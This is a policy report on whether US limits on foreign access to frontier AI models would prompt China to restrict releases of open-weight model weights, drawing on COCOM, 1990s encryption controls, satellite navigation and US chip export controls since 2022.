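# Would limits on access to frontier AI models lead rival powers to restrict their open-weight models?

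## Open-weight models and what it would mean to restrict them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download and run. A closed model is available only through its developer's service, and its weights are kept private. In late 2026, American companies make the most capable closed models and Chinese companies make the most capable open-weight ones. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use two of its newest models. On 16 October, China's government published draft export controls that would cover the weights of the country's strongest models. This report asks whether American limits on access to models make Chinese limits on publishing weights more likely, by how much, and what would follow if both countries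 restricted their models.

### What a download changes

Training a language model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's output is useful. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025), describes them as the parameters that "determine its output in response to an input". Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the whole model.

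The developer of a closed model runs it on its own machines, so it sees the requests, can refuse them, can close an account and can replace or switch off the model. These controls don't apply to someone who has downloaded a model's weights. They can run the model on their own servers without sending their data to anyone, train it further on their own material, keep a version for as long as they like and publish an altered copy. They can also strip out the safety training, which worries security officials. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) identifies the removal of guardrails as the main drawback of openness.

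However, the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* In practice, only companies, universities, governments and cloud providers run them at that level, and the cloud providers sell access to everybody else.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it, because the copies are on other people's machines. Anthropic, by contrast, could disable both of its models for every customer in the world after the June order. It did so because it could not check each user's nationality in real time, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A state that tightens its rules on open-weight models in 2027 cannot take back what its companies published in 2026. The new rules affect only later models,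 and foreign users feel the loss gradually, as the models they already have fall behind.

How quickly a restriction would affect users depends on who publishes the models and how good they are. Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that released powerful models openly in 2025, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. In December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above the best American open model on a leaderboard where users compare and rate answers.

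A year later, Chinese models still lead among open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by looking back to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the top open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the top American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

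Other yardsticks give longer gaps:

| Source | What it measured | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best open model | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, first months of 2026 | General index, average | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| The same analysis | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Semafor, on the UK's AI safety institute, August 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4–7 months |
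| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks probably arises because developers can train towards tests they can see. Raschka also counts only publicly available closed models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Three months is therefore best read as a low estimate. For hacking, the skill that governments cite most often when they talk about control, half a year is a closer estimate.

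### How an export control reaches a model

To control exports, a government lists technologies and either forbids the export of each one or requires a licence from an agency. The list usually sets a threshold, because a name like "large model" would cover thousands of harmless products. It usually exempts published material, because nobody can control what the whole world already has.

China's draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to an existing catalogue. It would put 14 of the 40 under a prohibition and the other 26 under a licence requirement. According to 荣 (2026), in the Chinese news magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the core technology of a large model is covered if the model meets any one of three thresholds: at least 10^26 arithmetic operations of computing, at least two trillion parameters, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world.

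The threshold largely determines which Chinese models a restriction would cover. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about a seventeenth of the computing threshold. Thresholds based on parameter count or rank cover Chinese models sooner. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed two trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, qualifies by rank. A model also drops off the ranked list once ten better ones exist, without any official action.

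商务部 (2026), the announcement by China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The control therefore doesn't cover the published weights of Kimi K3, but it does cover the weights of its successor until Moonshot publishes them. The ministry promises automatic licences for that first publication, according to *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an official question-and-answer text carried by 央视新闻, the state broadcaster's news service. The Chinese phrase for the procedure means roughly "file it and it goes out".

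A state that wants to keep advanced AI from a rival can restrict chips, use of models through a service, or possession of model weights. Restricting chips makes it slower and more expensive for the rival to train and run any model. Restricting use through a service takes effect immediately, and the state can reverse it just as quickly. Restricting possession of the weights can mean blocking a private transfer to a particular foreign customer or blocking public release.

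The American order of June 2026 concerned the use of models through a service. China's October draft would still let foreigners use restricted Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces, but a company would need a licence to install such a model on a foreign customer's servers, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reported. So even if the draft was a response to the June order, it restricts something different. Oddly, a Chinese company would also face a harder procedure for supplying its best model to one foreign buyer than for releasing it to the whole world.

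### Five levels of restriction

"China restricts AI exports" could describe many different policies, so a forecast needs a scale. The scale below covers only the release of a leading general-purpose model's weights for public download by a Chinese developer. A model counts as leading if it would rank among the world's ten strongest open-weight models on the day of its release.

| Level | What the developer must do first | What would show it |
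|---|---|---|
| 0. No rule | Nothing beyond ordinary law on data and content | No export rule covers publication |
| 1. Registration | File information with an agency that has no stated power to refuse | A filing duty in force |
| 2. Automatic licence | Obtain a licence that the agency grants on application, without a decision on the merits | A rule that promises automatic grant, and waits of days |
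| 3. Case-by-case licence | Obtain a licence that the agency may refuse, delay or tie to conditions after it has examined the model | A rule that gives the agency this discretion, or a documented refusal |
| 4. Ban | Publication is unlawful and no licence is available | A prohibition in force |

China has been at level 1 since 16 October 2026, when a temporary duty to register came into force together with the draft. The draft would move it to level 2. Chinese state media reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October and so obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights" (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). That wording sounds more like permission than a notice on file, so the step from level 1 to level 2 may be smaller in practice than on paper. Registration has not halted leading releases. Moonshot released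 the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the duty began.

Some cases will not fit the table neatly, and it is better to settle them now than after the fact.

An automatic licence can become discretionary even if the text of the rule stays the same. It counts as level 3 if MOFCOM refuses an application to publish a leading model or takes more than sixty days to decide on one.

Beijing could also restrict open weights without using the law. Webster has no doubt that the government could stop companies from releasing weights "through legal or other means", and an instruction given by telephone would not appear in a catalogue. An informal instruction to withhold weights counts as level 3 if the authority or the company confirms it, or if two established news organisations report it independently. Some instructions will not meet this test, so a forecast scored by it will somewhat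 understate how much the state restricts.

Narrow bans do not count as restrictions on open-weight models here. The draft would prohibit exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls core data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Taken literally, this ban is level 4, but it would not affect ordinary releases of leading models. Licences for installing models on foreign customers' servers do not count either, however strict MOFCOM makes them, because they govern private transfers.

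### When companies close on their own

Developers can also stop releasing weights without a government rule. Epoch AI's database lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (September 2025) and Qwen 3.6 Plus (spring 2026) as available only through a programming interface. The same is true of Muse Spark from Meta, the American company whose open Llama models many Chinese labs first built on. No government required this. A developer with paying customers has a reason to stop giving its best product away.

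Companies also reverse these decisions. Baidu's chief executive was among China's loudest advocates of closed models until the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. ERNIE 5.0 is closed again. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed but later released an open version of Qwen3.8-Max. These changes were only business strategy, so counting releases would have wrongly suggested that Chinese policy was tightening or loosening every few months. For the forecast, a company that stops publishing weights therefore stays at the level set by the law (0, 1 or 2) unless there is evidence that it was instructed to stop.

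Commercial closures cannot always be separated from state restrictions, because a company that expects a restriction may close its models early and call the decision commercial. But treating every closure as a hint of state pressure would make the forecast impossible to disprove.

### Three reasons for a state to act, and the forecast question

Suppose China does reach level 3. That alone would not show that American limits caused it.

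A reciprocal restriction is one that a state puts on its own releases because its rival restricted its own. The clearest evidence of one would be a rule aimed at the rival alone, or an offer to lift the rule if the rival lifts its own. A rule aimed at the rival alone is impossible with published weights, because people in any country can download them. Beijing would have to withhold the model from everyone, including the developing countries it says it wants to help. Reciprocity therefore requires a greater sacrifice with open-weight models than with goods that customs officers can stop by destination, which is a reason to expect less of it.

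A country denied a technology can respond by substitution, which means building or buying a replacement without withholding anything in return. Chinese developers did something close to this after the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022. Meinhardt and colleagues describe how many adopted a design called mixture of experts, which gets better performance out of limited computing power, and then published the resulting models. If substitution is the main response, American limits on access to frontier models could even make China less likely to restrict its open-weight models, because a country without access to foreign closed models has more use for a large open ecosystem of its own.

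A state might also restrict weights for its own security, whatever its rival does. Webster thinks it entirely possible that cyber threats to Chinese interests will at some point lead Beijing to restrict weights, but he doubts that fear of dissidents will. MOFCOM gave security grounds in October. It called the revision routine, denied that it targeted any country, and spoke of malicious-code technology reaching non-state actors. But it also noted that other major economies have export controls of their own, and said that China was drawing on international practice. Foreign controls may therefore serve as a precedent even where they are not the motive. MOFCOM's denial is weak evidence, because a ministry would probably deny retaliating whether or not it was.

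The forecast question can now be put exactly. Let R be the event that, between 5 December 2026 and 31 December 2027, a Chinese restriction at level 3 or 4 takes effect on the publication of leading general-purpose models. A draft is not enough. Let L be the event that, in the same period and before any such restriction, the US government puts in force a measure that for at least thirty days stops users in China from using, through a service, a frontier model that American customers can use. Limits on chips do not count as L, nor do limits that American companies set without a government order. The quantities wanted are

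P(R | L) and P(R | not L),

the chance of a Chinese restriction with the American limit and the chance without it. If reciprocity is strong, the first is well above the second. If China acts only for its own security, the two are about equal, and both may still be high. If substitution dominates, the first may be the lower.

Part of the gap between the two numbers may come from events that would push both governments to act, rather than from the American limit itself. For example, a serious cyberattack carried out with a downloaded model might lead Washington to cut off foreign users and Beijing to hold back weights within the same month. L would then predict R without having caused it. This doesn't matter to a forecaster who only wants to predict what will happen, but an American official deciding whether to impose the limit needs to know how much of the gap would remain if the limit came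 without the attack.

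## COCOM and encryption controls, 1949–2000

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to limit what their companies could sell to the Soviet bloc and China. COCOM is the longest case of one bloc withholding technology from another, and the Soviet reaction to it matters most for a forecast about open-weight models. Moscow could have answered with a reciprocal restriction, withholding something the West needed, or with substitution, finding another way to get what it lacked. American encryption controls in the 1990s are a second case, where anyone could copy the controlled product for free, as anyone can copy published weights today.

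### How COCOM worked

The United States, Britain and France agreed on the general idea of COCOM in private talks after the Second World War, and by 1948 the United States was recruiting other West European governments. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the members completed the framework in November 1949 but probably never wrote the agreement down. COCOM opened on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Eight more countries, including West Germany and Japan, joined by 1953, and Spain and Australia brought the total to 17 in the 1980s.

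No treaty bound COCOM's members. Their delegates met in Paris, mostly out of public view, and West German officials told the congressional researchers that a formal COCOM would probably collapse because France would refuse to acknowledge it publicly. At first, American aid held the group together. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in US aid, while its trade with Eastern Europe totaled about $1.8 billion. A 1951 US law, the Battle Act, allowed Washington to stop aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods. The United States never did so, and by 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid.

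COCOM kept three lists. Its members argued little about the munitions and atomic energy lists, but they argued for forty years about the industrial list. That list covered "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members banned the sale of some of these goods, set quotas for others and allowed the rest if the seller monitored how the buyer used them.

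A company that wanted to sell a banned item had its government ask COCOM, in Paris, for an exception. Any member could block the request, but refusals were rare. In 1974 the members refused 12 of 1,380 requests, and in 1977 they refused 31 of 1,087. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases, although American companies, which led the world in computers, filed a large share of the requests. Delay was the greater burden. COCOM's rules called for a decision within 18 days, but the United States regularly missed the deadline, and a presidential task force found that COCOM approval added an average of 40 days to most American export cases.

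A licensing system can therefore approve nearly every application and still discourage trade. Such a system for model weights would count as level 3 (a licence that the agency may refuse or delay) even if the agency refused fewer than 3 percent of applications.

### Looser, tighter, gone

The embargo list grew quickly and then shrank in the 1950s. It held 86 items in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. After the armistice, the members cut it to 170 items by August 1954 and 118 by July 1958. In the 1970s it stood at about 150. Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre compiled these numbers from national lists and private interviews because COCOM published nothing. The counts are a crude measure, since one item can cover a whole class of computers, but the trend is clear enough. From the Korean War until 1957, the members applied stricter rules to China than to the Soviet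 Union.

According to a CIA paper from the early 1980s, COCOM loosened its controls because Soviet industry had learned to make more of the listed goods, many members wanted the trade that détente offered, and suppliers outside COCOM sold the same goods.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 reversed the trend for a while. Washington stopped approving most exceptions and pressed for tougher control lists in the 1982–83 review. Its allies went along until their own companies stood to lose money. In June 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European firms from using American technology in a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their firms to honour the contracts, and Reagan dropped the attempt in November.

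COCOM lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed, and it closed on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was established in July 1996 with 33 founding members, including Russia and several former Soviet allies. It aims to limit the spread of weapons and sensitive goods to any dangerous buyer, rather than to a particular bloc. Its members agree on common control lists and report certain sales and refusals to one another, but each government makes its own licensing decisions and none can veto another's exports. Such a group can't coordinate an embargo against a major power, especially one that is a member.

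### The Toshiba–Kongsberg machine tools

The best-known breach of COCOM's rules involved milling machines for ship propellers. Propellers with smoothly curved blades make less noise, which makes submarines harder to find. Cutting such blades requires a computer-controlled machine that can move its cutting head along several axes at once, and COCOM banned sales of these machines to the Soviet Union.

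In the early 1980s two companies sold the Soviet Union equipment that COCOM restricted. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* lists four giant five-axis milling machines, worth $10.7 million, that the Japanese company Toshiba Machine shipped as drilling machines. The Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik supplied the numerical controllers. Its representative told Norway's trade ministry that the controllers would run less sophisticated equipment at a civilian site in Leningrad, and the paperwork described them as spare parts. Specialists travelled to Leningrad to install the controllers and signed a five-year service agreement. All the machines were running by late 1984.

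COCOM had no inspectors and relied on national ministries, which in turn relied on what companies wrote on their forms. According to a National Academies study of Japanese controls, Japan's system rested largely on trust between officials and firms and had worked for more than thirty years without a major controversy. COCOM learned of Toshiba Machine's sale from a letter sent in December 1985 by a former employee of a trading company that had helped arrange it. Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denial. After the sale became public in 1987, members of the US Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, and Congress later barred the two offending companies from US government contracts.

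American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, but the timing fits poorly. The Soviet navy had quieter submarines at sea by the end of the 1970s, and an American spy ring led by John Walker had already told the Soviets how well the US Navy could hear their submarines. The machines probably helped with later classes, though nobody outside the Soviet shipyards could say how much.

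This smuggling operation went unnoticed until an insider wrote a letter, even though it required false labels, heavy freight, foreign technicians and years of servicing. Smuggling model weights requires only a hard drive or a network connection.

### How the Soviet bloc got what it wanted

In February 1951 John McCloy, the US High Commissioner for Germany, told a conference of ambassadors in Frankfurt that any break in East–West trade would probably come from Moscow, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. This forecast of large-scale retaliation was wrong. By the second half of 1953 the Soviet Union was signing trade agreements across Western Europe and ordering fishing vessels, cargo ships and machinery.

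The Soviet Union bought what it could and copied much of the rest. In the late 1960s its leaders decided to build a family of computers compatible with IBM's System/360 instead of developing the best Soviet designs further. The first machines in the series, called ES EVM in Russian, appeared in the early 1970s, and East European countries built parts of the range. Compatibility let Soviet users run a large library of IBM software without paying for it. It also committed Soviet engineers to following IBM, because they could start copying a machine only after IBM had shipped it.

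The Soviet Union stole Western technology as well as copying it. The chapter on technology flows in *Reassessing Cold War Europe* covers both the open purchase of advanced equipment and industrial espionage. The best evidence on the spying came from Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the KGB's technology branch, who passed about 4,000 documents to French intelligence in 1981 and 1982. They showed that Soviet ministries sent the spies annual lists of what they wanted, then reported how much each acquisition had saved. A 1985 US government paper reported one such claim, that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved Soviet designers about five years of work. The officials who wrote these reports had good reason to exaggerate, so the figures are better evidence of how highly the ministries valued the stolen material than of what it was worth.

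The Soviet Union also had domestic programmes. In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev approved a new centre for microelectronics at Zelenograd, outside Moscow, after two American engineers, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, lobbied for it. Both had spied for the Soviet Union and then fled there. The centre produced working chips, many of them copies of American designs.

None of this involved withholding anything from the West. The Soviet Union even sold Western companies licences for some of its industrial methods, including a technique for casting aluminium in an electromagnetic field.

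### The manganese cut

In one apparent exception, the Soviet Union was reported to have answered the American ban on exports of industrial machinery, in force since March 1948, with an "unofficial embargo" on shipments of manganese and chromium ores. It had plenty of both. Steelmakers needed about 13 pounds of manganese for each ton of steel in 1949, and they needed chromium for stainless and other special steels. *America Permits Export of Oil Plant to Soviet* (1949), a New York dispatch published that September in New Zealand's Greymouth Evening Star, reported the embargo but added that 40,000 tons of ore were on their way to American ports again.

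Soviet shipments of manganese and chrome to the United States did fall. *Manganese* (1952), a summary of talks at an American mining engineers' meeting, reports figures from Norwood Melcher of the US Bureau of Mines showing that the Soviet Union supplied 34 percent of American manganese imports in 1948, shipped only a fifth as much in 1949, and sent only token amounts after that. An American newspaper item from 1950, *American Industry Solves Problem*, puts the Soviet share of manganese imports at 15 percent in the first four months of 1949 and 1 percent in the same months of 1950. NATO's *Chromium* (1963) dates the cut in Soviet chrome sales to the United States to 1950.

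Whether Moscow meant the cutoff as retaliation is less certain, since it announced no embargo. Geopolitical Monitor's *The Rise and Fall of the US Strategic Mineral* dates the cutoff to 1948, after the start of the Berlin blockade. The blockade itself began three months after the American machinery ban, so the timing doesn't show whether Moscow was responding to the ban or to the wider conflict. Moscow also had less use for dollars once it could buy less with them, but this doesn't explain why it held back goods that mattered to American heavy industry while still selling Americans furs and caviar, as the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1950) reports. However, Soviet manganese deliveries to Western Europe did not rise to make up for the lost American sales, which hints that Soviet steelworks wanted the ore. Retaliation is still the likelier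 explanation, perhaps with other motives mixed in.

The Soviet cut in manganese and chrome shipments achieved very little. India, the Gold Coast (now Ghana) and South Africa increased their shipments so much that total American manganese imports rose by about 290,000 short tons in 1949 and by the same amount again in 1950. Some steelmakers had to use a lower-grade alloy, which raised their costs slightly but did not harm the steel. The US government stockpiled more than three years' supply of chrome ore during the 1950s. Soviet chrome reappeared on the American market in 1958, and by 1963 mine owners in Turkey and Southern Rhodesia were accusing Moscow of dumping it there.

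Moscow restricted minerals that other countries could also mine. It gave up export earnings and led its customer to buy elsewhere. It did not try anything comparable again while COCOM existed.

### What the embargo cost, and whether it worked

American exports to communist countries fell from more than $173 million a quarter in 1947 to less than $150,000 in the last quarter of 1951, according to Charles Sawyer, the US commerce secretary (The Press, 1952). The loss was small relative to the US economy. The later costs fell on high-technology companies, which lost sales to competitors and waited for licences even when they sold to allies. A National Academies panel estimated in 1987 that US national security controls had cost the country about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985, though that estimate covers much more than trade with the Soviet bloc.

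Nobody has a comparable figure for the Soviet side. In 1950 two State Department officials, Marcia Harrison and Willis Armstrong, drafted a memorandum rejecting the US embassy's hopes of breaking the Soviet economy. Their assessment, which has held up well, was that trade controls were "a delaying tactic" that could slow Soviet industry but not stop it, because the country had its own resources and scientists and depended on the West mainly for technology.

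Historians and analysts still disagree about whether COCOM worked. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that it did "for all intents and purposes". The political scientists Lind and Mastanduno (2025) stress in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, published by AFSA, the American diplomats' association, finds little hard evidence either way and notes that the CIA was "consistently bearish" about the controls.

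Part of the disagreement is about COCOM's goal. The Toshiba case and the Soviet copies of IBM computers are strong evidence that it failed to keep particular machines out of Soviet hands. But the IBM copies suggest that it succeeded if the goal was to keep Soviet industry some years behind, since the Soviet Union spent two decades reproducing outdated computers. It is harder still to tell how much of the lag the embargo caused, because Soviet planning also held back innovation and there is no Cold War without the embargo to compare against.

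Lind and Mastanduno also argue that control regimes expand over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. The early growth of COCOM's control list fits that pattern, but the list then shrank for long stretches because members wanted to trade.

The embargo was also easy to maintain because the two blocs traded so little with each other, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* points out. Even so, West European governments stopped well short of ending all trade, probably because they feared the political and economic repercussions, as Førland's *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'* (1991) suggests.

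### Encryption: controlling something anyone can copy

Published knowledge was a problem for export controls from the start. In October 1949 the US Commerce Department began asking companies to consult it before sending advanced technical data abroad. The scheme was voluntary and did not cover published material. Harrison and Armstrong defended the exemption, arguing that limits on publishing unclassified data would slow American research and that this research mattered more to national security than any restriction.

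Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Longer keys are stronger, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a State Department licence to export it. The government generally allowed exports of mass-market software with 40-bit keys, so the browser company Netscape shipped a strong version to Americans and a weak one to everybody else. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a message encrypted by the weak version, using spare time on his institute's computers.

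Classifying encryption as a munition let the government restrict its export even if foreigners could buy it elsewhere. Ordinary American export law barred most controls imposed by the United States alone on goods available abroad, as the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains, but munitions fell under a different law that had no such rule. When President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996, his order exempted them from the rule.

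By then the software was already abroad. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread overseas through the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The export rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters had meanwhile printed PGP's source code and shipped the volumes to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages back into a working program.

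The State Department made the same distinction in 1994, when it allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which contained pages of source code, but refused permission to export a disk holding the same code. Phil Karn, the engineer who had applied, sued and lost in a federal court. But Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, persuaded a federal judge that source code is speech protected by the US Constitution. An appeals panel agreed with him in May 1999, but the full court decided to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. In April 2000 another appeals court also found that source code is protected speech, in the case of Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website.

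The American controls gave an advantage to companies and programmers outside American jurisdiction, who filled the gap the controls had left. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Some were better known than their American equivalents. Tatu Ylönen, a Finnish researcher, wrote SSH, a program for logging in securely to remote computers. Two programmers in Australia wrote SSLeay, which became OpenSSL, the software that now protects a large share of the world's websites.

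The government gave way in stages and abandoned most of the system in January 2000. From then on, someone who wanted to publish encryption source code online only had to send the government a copy or the web address. On the scale for model weights, that was a move from level 3 (a case-by-case licence) to level 1 (registration).

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity* that the controls failed and that open-weight models raise the same problem in a new form. The controls did fail to stop determined users, who could get strong encryption throughout the 1990s. They had more effect on everyone else, because most people use the encryption that comes with their software, and for several years that encryption was weak outside the United States. Intelligence agencies probably benefited, though they have not said how much. The weakness also outlasted the policy, and in 2015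 researchers showed that attackers could still force many websites and browsers to use the export-grade keys of the 1990s.

No important foreign government responded to the American controls by withholding its own encryption from Americans. Some did restrict encryption for reasons of their own. In 1999, China introduced rules that required official approval to make, sell or import commercial encryption products. Their purpose was control at home rather than retaliation against the United States.

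### Satellite navigation

Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate than the military one, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of being cut off was enough to make others build their own systems. Europe's Galileo, China's BeiDou and Russia's revived GLONASS together cost tens of billions of dollars. Europe built Galileo partly for the industry and the prestige, but it did so despite being a US ally with little reason to expect a cutoff.

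All three systems give a basic civilian signal to anyone with a receiver, and most phones now combine several of them. American control over a service used worldwide led to more free alternatives. If Chinese developers and officials react the same way to limits on American models, they will have more reason to publish their own.

### What carries over to model weights

State Department officials in 1950, the encryption rules of 2000 and China's draft of October 2026 all left published material uncontrolled. Controls on published weights are as futile as controls on published code, because both can be copied. Abiri (2025) goes further in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, arguing that AI capabilities spread so fast that no lead lasts. The paper cites a gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

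Unpublished weights would be easier to control than encryption was. In the 1990s a single graduate student could write good encryption software, and the mathematics was in textbooks. Only a few organisations can train a leading AI model, and the Chinese government can regulate all the Chinese ones. Chinese developers also have no equivalent of the American courts that treated source code as protected speech. Encryption from 1999 with a long key is still secure, but a model from 2026 will soon fall behind newer ones, so stopping new releases could have an effect within a year or two.

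In the encryption dispute, the United States had the lead and tried to restrict its own publications, and foreign products replaced them. China now leads in open-weight models. If Beijing held back new weights, foreign users would turn to the next best models. On Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026, the strongest American open model trailed the strongest Chinese one by 84 days.

Restricting open weights would therefore give Chinese officials much less leverage than restricting mineral exports. The Soviet Union sold little that the West could not buy from someone else, which is why the manganese cut failed. China dominates the refining of rare earths and several other minerals that American and European factories cannot quickly replace. If Beijing wanted to punish Washington for limiting access to American AI models, it would probably restrict those minerals before it told Moonshot or DeepSeek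 to stop publishing their weights.

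## US chip controls on China since 2022

US controls on AI chips are the closest test so far of how China reacts when the United States withholds something Chinese AI developers need. The controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, started requiring licences to send China the most advanced AI chips and some of the machines for making them. Over the next four years, China limited exports of critical minerals and supported its chip industry, but it made no export rule for published model weights until October 2026. Meanwhile, Chinese companies published more and better models, and some researchers think the chip controls were one reason.

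### The rules and the gaps

BIS rates a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training leading models in 2023 and 2024, scores about 15,800.

| Date | What changed | The gap behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Licences for top AI chips, computers containing them and chipmaking tools | Earlier controls covered only named companies, such as Huawei |
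| 17 November 2023 | A test based on processing power; licences for Chinese-owned companies anywhere | Nvidia had designed chips to fall just outside the first rule |
| 2 December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Chinese chipmakers could still buy parts and tools abroad |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips up to the H200 class | None, since this was a loosening |
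| 31 May 2026 | Guidance that overseas subsidiaries still need licences | Doubt about whether an earlier requirement had lapsed |
| 19 November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Chinese companies could rent chips they couldn't buy |

The 2022 rule covered only chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia kept the H100's calculating speed, cut the speed of its links from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the H800. BIS later said such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (quoted in The Republic of Agora, 2025, a site that republishes think-tank reports).

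The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced its 2022 chip rule with little warning, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. In 2023 it dropped the test based on the speed of links between chips, which ended sales of Nvidia's H800 to China. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also set a presumption that it would deny licences for exports to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they were. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about a seventh of the H100's processing power but more memory, so it was good at running trained models but poor at training them. The US government required licences for the H20 in April 2025, then let sales resume that summer.

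High-bandwidth memory feeds data to the processor. Without it, a powerful chip could sit idle up to 90 percent of the time, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. China's chipmakers relied on foreign suppliers for this memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) covered American exports and some goods made abroad with American technology.

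President Trump reversed course in December 2025 and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which matches the H100's processing power and has better memory. The resulting rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), set a ceiling of 21,000 TPP. Exporters must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their chips, send samples to an independent American laboratory, and ship China no more than half as many chips as they ship to customers in the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so on paper Alibaba had a better chance of a licence for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Malaysia.

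The Malaysian subsidiary may not have thought it needed a licence. In January 2025, BIS had moved the requirement for Chinese-owned companies into a different part of its regulations as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would also have covered some model weights. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* traces the confusion to the requirement's move. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), the guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the 2023 requirement had stayed in force throughout. Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) reported that Beijing criticised the guidance, although lawyers saw it more as a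 clarification than a new curb. Data centres could keep using the chips they already had.

### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could lawfully rent time on chips it was not allowed to buy. For nearly twenty years the US government had not treated the sale of computing power over the internet as an export (Mondaq, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). The House of Representatives passed a bill to change this in 2024, but the bill stalled in the Senate and the House then passed a revised version, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

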